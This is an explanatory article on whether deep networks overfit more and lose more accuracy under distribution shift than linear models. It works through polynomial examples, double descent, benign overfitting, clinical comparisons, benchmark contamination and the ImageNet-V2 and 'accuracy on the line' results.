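# Overfitting and distribution shift: are deep networks more fragile than linear models?

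## What are overfitting and distribution shift, and what makes a model linear?

A model is a formula for making predictions, with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets using examples with known answers. Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in those examples, so that the model predicts new examples from the same source less accurately than it could have. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to, which may come from another hospital, year or population. Either can make a model less accurate than it looked in development, and people often treat them as one problem. Many people think deep networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition and language software, are more prone to both than linear models, the weighted sums that statisticians have used since the nineteenth century.

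### Training error and test error

Write x for the inputs (a patient's age, a set of laboratory values, the pixels of a scan) and y for the outcome to predict. The standard theory assumes that pairs (x, y) come from one fixed probability distribution P, the training distribution. A model f turns x into a prediction f(x), and a loss function puts a price on each miss: the squared difference for a number, say, or one point for a wrong diagnosis and none for a right one. What one would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over everything P could produce:

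R(f) = E[loss(y, f(x))]

Nobody can compute a model's average loss over the whole distribution, because we only have a sample from it. The average loss over that sample is the training error, or empirical risk. Fitting a model mostly means searching a set of formulas for one with low training error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning this way, with neural networks as the set to search. Linear regression searches a set of weighted sums.

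Training error is typically lower than the risk, sometimes far lower, because the search picks the formula that best suits these particular examples, including their chance patterns (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). Developers therefore usually hold out a test set of examples from the same source that play no part in the fitting. The average loss on them, the test error, is a fair estimate of the risk only if developers don't use the test set to make choices during development. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) advises against reusing it from one round of development to the next, since this can make the estimates unrealistic. Developers keep a separate validation set for those choices.

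### Ten points, a straight line and a degree-9 curve

Wang and Ji (2025), in *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, give a small example that shows the whole problem. They took ten points from a sine curve, added random noise to each, and fitted polynomials of rising degree K by least squares:

ŷ = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x² + … + θ_K x^K

With K = 1 the best fit is a straight line, 0.78 − 0.26x. It misses the wave and has a high error on both the ten training points and new ones, which is underfitting. A cubic (K = 3) follows the wave well. With K = 9 there are ten coefficients for ten points, so the curve can pass exactly through every point, noise included. Fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation. The training error is zero, but the curve swings wildly between the points and the test error rises sharply. The largest coefficient in the cubic is 1.95, whereas the degree-9 fit has coefficients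 such as 285.53 and −221.32, which produce very large terms that cancel at the ten points but not between them.

Now suppose someone repeated the exercise many times, each time with ten fresh points. The straight lines would come out much alike, and all wrong in the same way. The degree-9 curves would disagree violently with one another, even if their average lay near the sine. Statisticians call the systematic miss bias and the scatter between refits variance. For squared error the two add up, together with the noise that no model can predict:

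expected error = noise + bias² + variance

*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) includes this experiment with a noisy cosine. Polynomials of degree 1 have high bias and low variance, those of degree 15 have low bias and high variance, and degree 5 strikes a reasonable balance. On small, noisy samples, a simpler polynomial can predict better than a tenth-degree one even when a tenth-degree polynomial generated the data, according to *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018). Much of the case for linear models is that they have lower variance in exchange for some bias.

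There are other ways to reduce variance. One is more data: with 100 points instead of ten, Wang and Ji's degree-9 polynomial follows the sine closely. Another is regularisation, which in its explicit form adds a penalty for large coefficients to the quantity that the computer minimises:

training error + λ × (size of the coefficients)

The size can be measured as the sum of the squared coefficients (ridge regression) or the sum of their absolute values (the LASSO), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Wang and Ji applied the LASSO to the same ten points and the same degree-9 formula. With λ at about 0.0025, the coefficient that had been 285.53 fell to 0.02, the next six rounded to zero, and the curve was smooth and close to the sine. With λ at about 400, the penalty far outweighed the fit to the data, and the curve underfitted.

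So a flexible formula need not overfit, and its number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether it will. The same penalties work on neural networks, and developers also limit overfitting indirectly, for example by stopping training early. Some very large models don't follow the textbook pattern, because their test error falls again once they grow past the size at which they fit the training data exactly. This is called double descent.

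### What a linear model and a deep network compute

A linear model outputs a weighted sum of a fixed set of input features:

s = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θ_N x_N

Wang and Ji's first example has a single feature, floor area. From six flats near their university in Beijing, they estimate a monthly rent of 82.6 yuan per square metre plus 228.4 yuan. They then predict the rent of a 20-square-metre flat, which is less than half the size of the smallest in their data, so the data can't confirm that the line still holds there. For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression passes such a sum, s, through the fixed S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to get a probability.

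"Linear" describes how the weights enter the formula, so a plot of a linear model's predictions can be curved. The degree-9 polynomial in the standard picture of overfitting is a weighted sum of x, x², x³ and so on up to x⁹, which makes it a linear model in those nine features. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) likewise treats polynomial fitting as a special case of linear regression. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a model is linear relative to a fixed set of features, so changing the features changes what counts as linear.

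A deep network makes its own features. Its first layer computes many weighted sums of the inputs and bends each one with a simple non-linear function σ, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on:

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, s = w·h_L + b

Without the nonlinear function σ, a deep network would reduce to a single weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it had. Training adjusts every weight in every layer. Ordinary linear regression has an exact formula for its weights, but deep networks have none, so training starts from an initial guess and improves it in many small steps.

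The last step of the network, w·h_L + b, is a linear model whose features are h_L, the output of the layers below. One can take a network pretrained on a large, broad dataset, hold its layers fixed, and fit only w and b to a new task. This model, called a linear probe, is linear in the network's features but highly non-linear in the pixels. A report that "the linear model" held up better is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which features the model used.

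### Three kinds of shift

A held-out test set measures error on more data from P. When a hospital in another city adopts the model, its patients come from some other distribution, and the estimate no longer applies. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays put.

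**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) with P(y | x) unchanged. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) gives the example of urban and rural hospitals, which treat different populations. The rural patients may be older, for example, while patients of the same age with the same test results run the same risk in both places. This is the mildest case in principle. A predictor that has captured P(y | x) remains valid, as Castro and colleagues note, provided that the training data cover the kinds of patient seen later and the model is not too simple for the true relationship.

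**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. It suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of diseases that become more or less common over time while their symptoms stay the same. Suppose a finding appears on the scans of 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of those with the finding have it. In a general practice where 1% of patients have the disease, only about 8% of those with the finding do, so a model that still predicts 50% is badly wrong.

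**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now goes with a different outcome. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays that radiologists would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but might label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. Two hospitals with different rules for labelling the same scan would produce the same effect. Concept shift can occur even when the overall rate of an outcome stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a disease that is equally common in two populations overall but differs in frequency at given ages.

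Authors use these terms differently, so readers of the medical literature should check definitions. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* uses "label shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which most other authors call concept shift.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, judge that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three. Castro and colleagues describe a plausible example in which a model for prostate cancer is developed on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. Both the image quality and the anatomy in the images change. Because image quality and age were correlated in the training data, the model may also have learned a false link between image quality and cancer risk.

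### Failing without overfitting

The ten-point example also shows that overfitting and failure under shift are separate problems. The cubic did not overfit, and it would predict new points well if they came from the same stretch of the curve. Judging by the coefficients, that stretch runs from x = 0 to about 6.3, one full wave. At x ≈ 7.9, a quarter of a wave further on, the sine is back at its peak of 1, but the cubic gives roughly 5 (the published coefficients are rounded) and the straight line, which if anything underfitted, gives −1.3. The inputs have moved, but the relation between x and y is the same. More data from the old range would not help much. In the polynomial experiments of *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, predictions deteriorated quickly outside the training range even with ten thousand points.

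*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) makes the same distinction for hospital software. An overfitted model relies partly on patterns that are in the training data by chance, so it does worse on new patients even at the same hospital. A model that fails under shift may rely on patterns that are real where it was trained. For example, which machine took an X-ray, or whether a laboratory ran a test at the weekend, can carry true information about patients at one hospital. Such a pattern also holds in randomly held-out data from that hospital, but it can be worthless at another. Lasko, Strobl and Stead also think that a noticeable part of the reported failures between sites is unrecognised overfitting, so a drop in accuracy at a new hospital is not enough to identify the cause.

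The problem predates deep learning. Lasko and colleagues trace it to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. Warner's method, naive Bayes, is linear because it amounts to adding up one fixed weight per symptom.

### The claim, and three ways to score it

"Deep networks are more fragile" combines two claims, that they overfit more and that they lose more performance when the data change. Tests on data from the same source as the training data can settle the first, but the second requires data from somewhere else. Lin and colleagues defend a conditional version of the second claim. They argue that a linear model can outperform a deep network in a new setting if the relationships that fail to carry over are mainly curves, thresholds and interactions that the linear model cannot represent. If the unstable relationship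 is itself linear, the model has no such protection. Their preprint relies on a review of earlier work and a simple theorem, without new experiments, so how often that condition holds in practice remains an empirical question.

The answer also depends on the yardstick. Researchers call data from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and data from a different one out-of-distribution (OOD). The plainest score is **OOD accuracy**, the share of correct predictions after the shift. The **shift gap** is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, with both measured on examples that training did not use, so that overfitting does not inflate the gap. (Gardner and colleagues subtract the other way round, and their gaps are negative when accuracy falls.)

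These two scores can rank models differently. Suppose a network is right 92% of the time at its home hospital and 80% at a new one, while logistic regression is right 80% and 76% of the time. The network has the larger gap, 12 points against 4, but it is still the better choice for patients at the new hospital because it is more accurate there. A small gap alone is little evidence that a model is good, since deciding yes-or-no diagnoses by coin toss would be right about half the time at both hospitals.

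Accuracy before a shift also tends to predict accuracy after it. Across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two. A third score, **effective robustness**, accounts for this by measuring how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its ID accuracy would predict. It separates models that resist the shift itself from models that were just more accurate to begin with.

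## Do deep networks overfit more than linear models when the test data match the training data?

The usual reason for expecting deep networks to overfit more than linear models is that they have more parameters. In the ten-point example, test error fell and then rose as the polynomial gained coefficients, and the classical view is that other models follow the same U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will typically predict new data poorly. Many deep networks have far more parameters than training examples and fit those examples exactly, so by that rule they should predict new data poorly.

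### Networks can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how much a network can memorise. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and made a copy in which they replaced every label with a random one. The copy contains nothing to learn, so a network can only reach low training error on it by memorising. They then trained several networks on both versions. These are the accuracies with explicit regularisation switched off:

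| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are designs for images, and the other two are plain networks. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test images right, where guessing would get 0.1%.

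Capacity here means a network's ability to fit arbitrary labels. The small Inception network had the same capacity in both runs, yet its test accuracy was about 86% in one and 10% in the other, so we can't predict from capacity alone how badly a model will overfit. Traditional guarantees based on capacity become uninformative for such networks because they must also hold when the labels are random.

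The networks in the experiment could still overfit. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. Regularisation also improved test accuracy, more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the larger Inception network reached 77.84% test accuracy with all the regularisation and 59.80% with none.

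Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the random-label training and measured how much the networks use different connections for different classes of image. For the ImageNet network, the average separation between classes was 0.008 before training, 0.012 after training on random labels and 0.365 after training on the true labels. They devised this measure themselves, but the results suggest that a network that memorises random labels learns almost nothing about the classes.

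Zhang and colleagues point out that linear models can memorise too, since one with at least as many features as examples can generally fit any labels. They fitted such models exactly to real data by solving a system of linear equations. The test error was 1.2% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, with features from a layer of untrained random image filters, it was 17%, and a ridge penalty lowered it to 15%. The small Inception network's error without regularisation was about 14%, so a linear model that also fitted every training label achieved most of the network's accuracy.

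### Double descent, step by step

Belkin and colleagues explained how a model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well. They measured test error as models grew past the size needed for an exact fit. Their clearest experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits and a growing number N of random features, each a fixed wave-like function of the pixels. They trained only the weight on each feature. They describe this as a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, but it is also a linear model because the features are fixed.

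As the number of features, N, increased, test error first fell and then rose to a sharp peak near N = 10,000, the number of examples. At the peak, the model has just enough features to fit every example, so it has to use whatever weights achieve this, however large. It gives large weights to features that barely show up in the data in order to fit noise. The classifier at the peak had no predictive ability.

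Beyond the peak, many different sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm, or smallest sum of squared weights. Each added feature gives more ways to fit the data, so the smallest available norm tends to shrink and the fitted function becomes smoother. In a one-dimensional example with ten points, the norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000. On the digits, test error in this second descent fell below the lowest point of the original U.

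In linear regression, gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, reaches the smallest-norm solution without being explicitly constrained to, as long as all weights start at zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) includes the standard proof. Researchers suspect that training favours simple solutions in deep networks too, but the theory there is much less complete.

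For a classifier with K outputs trained on n examples, the peak is closer to n × K parameters than to n, because the model has roughly K numbers to fit per example. Belkin and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 digits in ten classes and found the peak at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. By the same calculation, the peak for ImageNet would be at about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had, and Belkin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary U-shaped curve describes those networks better.

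*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) restates a more general hypothesis that the peak comes when the number of training examples matches the largest number that the whole training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises that number, so it can also produce a peak. Label noise makes the peak worse. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that when networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% of labels corrupted, the peak grew with the corruption and moved towards larger networks. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) also reports double descent on the standard labels of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so artificial noise isn't essential.

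*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that developers should not expect the double descent peak when they stop training early, and that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent is therefore more useful as evidence against judging overfitting by the number of parameters than as a guide to choosing a network's size.

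### How badly linear regression can overfit

For linear regression, Hastie and colleagues derive the height of the peak. Suppose p uncorrelated features of equal variance, n examples, noise of variance σ² and a true signal of variance r². Let γ = p/n. As n and p grow together, the error beyond the unavoidable noise approaches

σ² γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

r² (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

Both expressions grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The table shows their values for a model with 100 features, σ² = 1 and r² = 5. The formulas are only approximate at these sizes.

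| Training examples | Error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 |
| 90 | 9.5 |
| 110 | 10 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

A model that ignored all 100 features and always predicted the average would have an error of 5, half that of ordinary linear regression with 110 examples. Linear regression also does worse with 90 examples than with 50. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect by adding data while holding the number of features fixed.

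A linear model can therefore overfit very badly, and this could realistically happen in a study with 100 measurements on each of 110 patients. Regularisation removes most of this risk. In this setting, a well-tuned ridge penalty beats exact fitting at every ratio of features to examples. Hastie and colleagues prove that cross-validation, which tests each candidate penalty on examples left out of the fit, finds the right penalty strength when the sample is large.

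In the example above, adding features past the peak never brings the error back down to what a small set of features would give. But when the features are many noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities, each new feature adds information about those quantities, and Hastie and colleagues find that error can keep falling as features are added. The best ridge penalty can even shrink to zero, which means that fitting the training data exactly works best.

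### When fitting the noise does little harm

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for the smallest-norm solution. Roughly, the data need a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and a very large number of low-variance directions, over which the label noise spreads. New examples vary little along the low-variance directions, so the errors there hardly affect predictions.

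Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances in the different directions, and let the first k be the strong ones. Up to constant factors, the noise adds this much error:

σ² (k/n + n/R), where R = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v²_{k+1} + v²_{k+2} + …)

R is the number of weak directions, adjusted downward if their variances are unequal. The number of strong directions must be small compared with the number of examples, n, and R must be large compared with n. The total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction must also be small compared with n, or the fit will distort the signal.

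If a dataset has 1,000 examples, ten strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.0001, all uncorrelated, then k/n is 10/1,000 and n/R is 1,000/100,000. Both are 0.01, so the noise adds little error. With only 2,000 weak features, n/R would be 0.5, fifty times as large. According to *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024), a model that meets the conditions behaves much like ridge regression, because the many weak features act as a penalty built into the data.

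These conditions are strict. If the distribution stays fixed and has infinitely many directions, the variances must fall at almost exactly one rate, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting occurs more easily when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the sample. It can also depend on the shape of the distribution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results when the fit minimises the sum of absolute weights.

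Deep networks, whose success prompted this theory, mostly don't meet the benign standard. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. When the network fitted every label, its test error rose with the number of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not eliminate the added error. They call this tempered overfitting, because the error settles above the best possible level but well below the error from guessing. Their example of catastrophic overfitting is a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points, like the degree-9 curve through ten points.

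They also found that stopping training early was an easy remedy. On a two-class version of MNIST, a network that saw the training data once approached the lowest possible error as the training set grew, while an identical network trained until it fit the data exactly did not. In this experiment, when training stopped mattered more than the number of parameters.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this behaviour is unique to networks. He fitted polynomials of degree 150 with a larger penalty on higher powers. These can fit pure noise exactly, but they produce a simple curve when the data allow one. In a smaller comparison, a degree-15 polynomial with that kind of penalty did at least as well as polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 without it, at every sample size and on all three problems he tried. Wilson does consider networks relatively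 distinctive in learning their own features. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their own theory, which takes the features as given.

### Comparisons at the sample sizes that applied researchers have

Most people who choose between logistic regression and a more flexible model have fewer than a million examples. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 medical studies that had compared the two. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight outcome events per predictor. Most studies scored models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't.

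On average, machine learning outperformed logistic regression only in the comparisons at high risk of bias. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average difference on the log-odds scale of AUC was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, that interval would correspond to a machine learning AUC of roughly 0.71 to 0.78. In the 137 comparisons at high risk, the average difference was 0.34 in favor of machine learning, equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of flexible models may therefore come from faulty testing. The review covered classification trees, random forests and support vector machines as well as neural networks, so it is only indirect evidence about deep learning.

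Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) tested deep networks in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images versus machine-learning datasets*. They predicted age and sex from the brain scans of volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, while increasing the sample towards 10,000 people. Linear models kept improving and did about as well as kernel methods and deep networks throughout, whereas deep networks did best on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. The networks' extra parameters therefore did not make them worse on brain scans, but gave them little advantage. Abrol and colleagues (2021) objected that such comparisons often give networks features that people have already engineered. In their tests on structural brain scans, networks that learned their own features did substantially better than standard methods.

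Pretraining has since weakened the rule that small datasets call for simple models. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a deep network called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables to make predictions for new tables without further training. On benchmark tables with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed tuned alternatives, including linear models. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, and benchmark tables are often cleaner than hospital records. Still, the result shows that a network can do well on a small sample if it has done most of its learning on other data.

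### Language models and tests that have leaked

Language models are deep networks trained on vast amounts of text, which may include the questions of a public benchmark or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. The test set is then no longer new data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

Researchers can test for overfitting by writing new questions to the original specification, as they have done for image test sets. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They matched their new set, GSM1k, to the original on measures including human success rates and the number of solution steps. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, and several families of models did worse on the new questions at almost every size. Models more likely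 to reproduce GSM8k questions word for word tended to show larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting, and every model could solve many problems it had never seen.

New competitions provide a similar test without researchers having to write questions. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems were released. It found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but the best models also did well on harder contests from 2025. In both studies, leaked questions inflated some scores, but memorised answers could not explain the strongest models' ability. Neither study compares language models with linear ones, and a leak would inflate the score of any model able to memorise the answers.

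### The answer depends on the sample

When data are noisy and limited to a thousand or so examples with a modest set of measured features, a regularised linear model is a sensible default. The clinical comparisons give little reason to expect a more flexible model to predict better, and a network trained from scratch has more ways to fit noise. A pretrained network can be a strong alternative even with this little data. The linear model does need its penalty, because without one it can do worse than no model at all when there are about as many features as examples.

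**Large samples.** A deep network's capacity usually helps when inputs such as photographs contain patterns that fixed features miss. Its test error can be lower than a linear model's even when it is far above the network's own training error. The brain-scan results show that a large sample alone does not guarantee this advantage.

Neither deep networks nor linear models have a general advantage once they fit every training label, including the noisy ones. In linear regression, the harm from fitting noise ranges from almost none to disastrous, depending on the number of features and how their variance is spread. In the image experiments, fitting noisy labels exactly did moderate, lasting harm to the networks' performance, much of which could have been avoided by stopping training sooner.

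## How much accuracy do deep and linear models lose under small shifts?

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on data from the same source as their training data. One of the smallest shifts comes from collecting a new test set by repeating the original process. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two image datasets from the random-label experiments.

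### Two test sets, collected again

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection the originals came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students then labelled the pictures, following the same instructions as the original labellers. For ImageNet, the researchers collected Flickr pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to pick out the ones that belonged to each category. The new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, have about 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively.

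Recht and colleagues ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new test sets. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Model | Old test set | New test set | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet, an early network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
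| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet losses were equal to about five years of progress. Random features and Fisher vectors were the best methods before deep networks became dominant. The random features model, a linear model with about 256,000 fixed image features, lost more points on CIFAR-10 than any network in the table. Fisher vectors are hand-designed features that normally feed a linear classifier. On ImageNet, they lost about as many points as the networks did, though the version tested was well below the method's published accuracy.

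### Did researchers overfit the old test sets?

Researchers had tuned models against these two test sets for almost ten years, so an obvious suspicion is that they had picked models that suited those particular images. This is overfitting to the test set, and it differs from the overfitting of a single training run. Recht and colleagues split each model's loss into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

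The adaptivity gap is the part of the loss due to tuning on the old test set, and the distribution gap is the part due to real differences between the old and new images. Sampling error comes from which images happened to end up in the new set. With 10,000 images, it is only about one point either way, far too little to explain a loss of 11 points.

No one can separate the first two parts for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. If tuning had inflated the scores, later models would have had more of it, and their gains on the old test set should shrink or vanish on the new one. The opposite happened. In percentage points, the best-fitting lines were

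CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting to the test set was an unlikely cause. Their data can't exclude a milder form that costs every model the same number of points, because that would leave the slope of the line as it is.

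Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder, and they tested this by varying how they selected the images. An image's selection frequency was the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category. On a test set of the most frequently picked images, with an average frequency of 0.93, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the old level. It was 3.2 points below the old level on a set with an average frequency of 0.85, and 11.8 points below on ImageNet-V2, with an average of 0.73. All three sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had checked the labels by hand. The gap of about 14 points between the first set and ImageNet-V2 is roughly the whole spread among the later networks in the study. People seem to be less sensitive to how the images are selected. In a small test on CIFAR-10, average human accuracy did not differ significantly between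 the old and new images.

### A scale on which the losses are alike

The two formulas work only over a limited range. For a model with 40% accuracy on the old test set, the CIFAR-10 formula gives an impossible −5% on the new one. Weak models, including most linear models that work directly on pixels, need a different scale.

Recht and colleagues found that the line fits better when both accuracies are on the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%, where there is little room left to move. The relationship is then

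probit(OOD accuracy) = slope × probit(ID accuracy) + intercept

Take an invented shift with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4. A model with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 1.245, which converts back to 89.3%. For a model with 60% ID accuracy, the probit goes from 0.253 to −0.147, or 44.2%. Other accuracies work the same way:

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | Shift gap in points |
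|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 89.3% | 5.7 |
| 80% | 67.1% | 12.9 |
| 60% | 44.2% | 15.8 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 9.3 |

The 60% model loses almost three times as many percentage points as the 95% model, but both lie exactly on the line, so neither is more robust than its accuracy predicts. The loss in percentage points is largest for models with middling accuracy and smaller for those with very low or very high accuracy.

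The actual losses on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern closely. The best network lost 2.9 points and random features lost 12.5, but if we convert the accuracies in the first table to probits, both lost 0.45. On ImageNet, the models in that table all lost between 0.31 and 0.36 probits, with Fisher vectors losing 0.32. The older methods and the deep networks were about equally fragile once we allow for their starting accuracy.

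### More than 3,000 models

Two older methods are a thin basis for a general conclusion. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on networks partway through training. Besides dozens of network designs, their collection included several kinds of model that learn no features of their own:

- logistic regression and ridge regression on the raw pixels;
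- nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images;
- kernel machines, which weigh up a new image's similarity to many training images;
- random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees.

For each shift, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy on the probit scale and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy perfectly.

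| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes in ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine of the classes in ImageNet pictures | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial changes in brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
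| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region of the world | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Logistic regression, nearest neighbours and kernel machines fell on the same line as the deep networks. Most of the evidence on linear models comes from CIFAR-10, with some from the satellite images and ImageNet. The tests on wildlife cameras and computer-drawn objects included only networks.

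Miller and colleagues weakened some of their networks, which partly answers the objection that pixel-based linear models are too inaccurate to compare with networks at the same accuracy. They saved a ResNet after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained others on as few as 1,000 of the 50,000 images. They also varied the ridge penalty of a linear classifier from almost zero to far above practical values. These changes moved models up or down the line, but hardly ever off it.

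That result bears on the link between overfitting and shift, because the penalty, training time and training set size largely determine how much a model overfits. A model that overfits CIFAR-10 has lower ID accuracy and correspondingly lower OOD accuracy, but overfitting does not seem to reduce its OOD accuracy any further.

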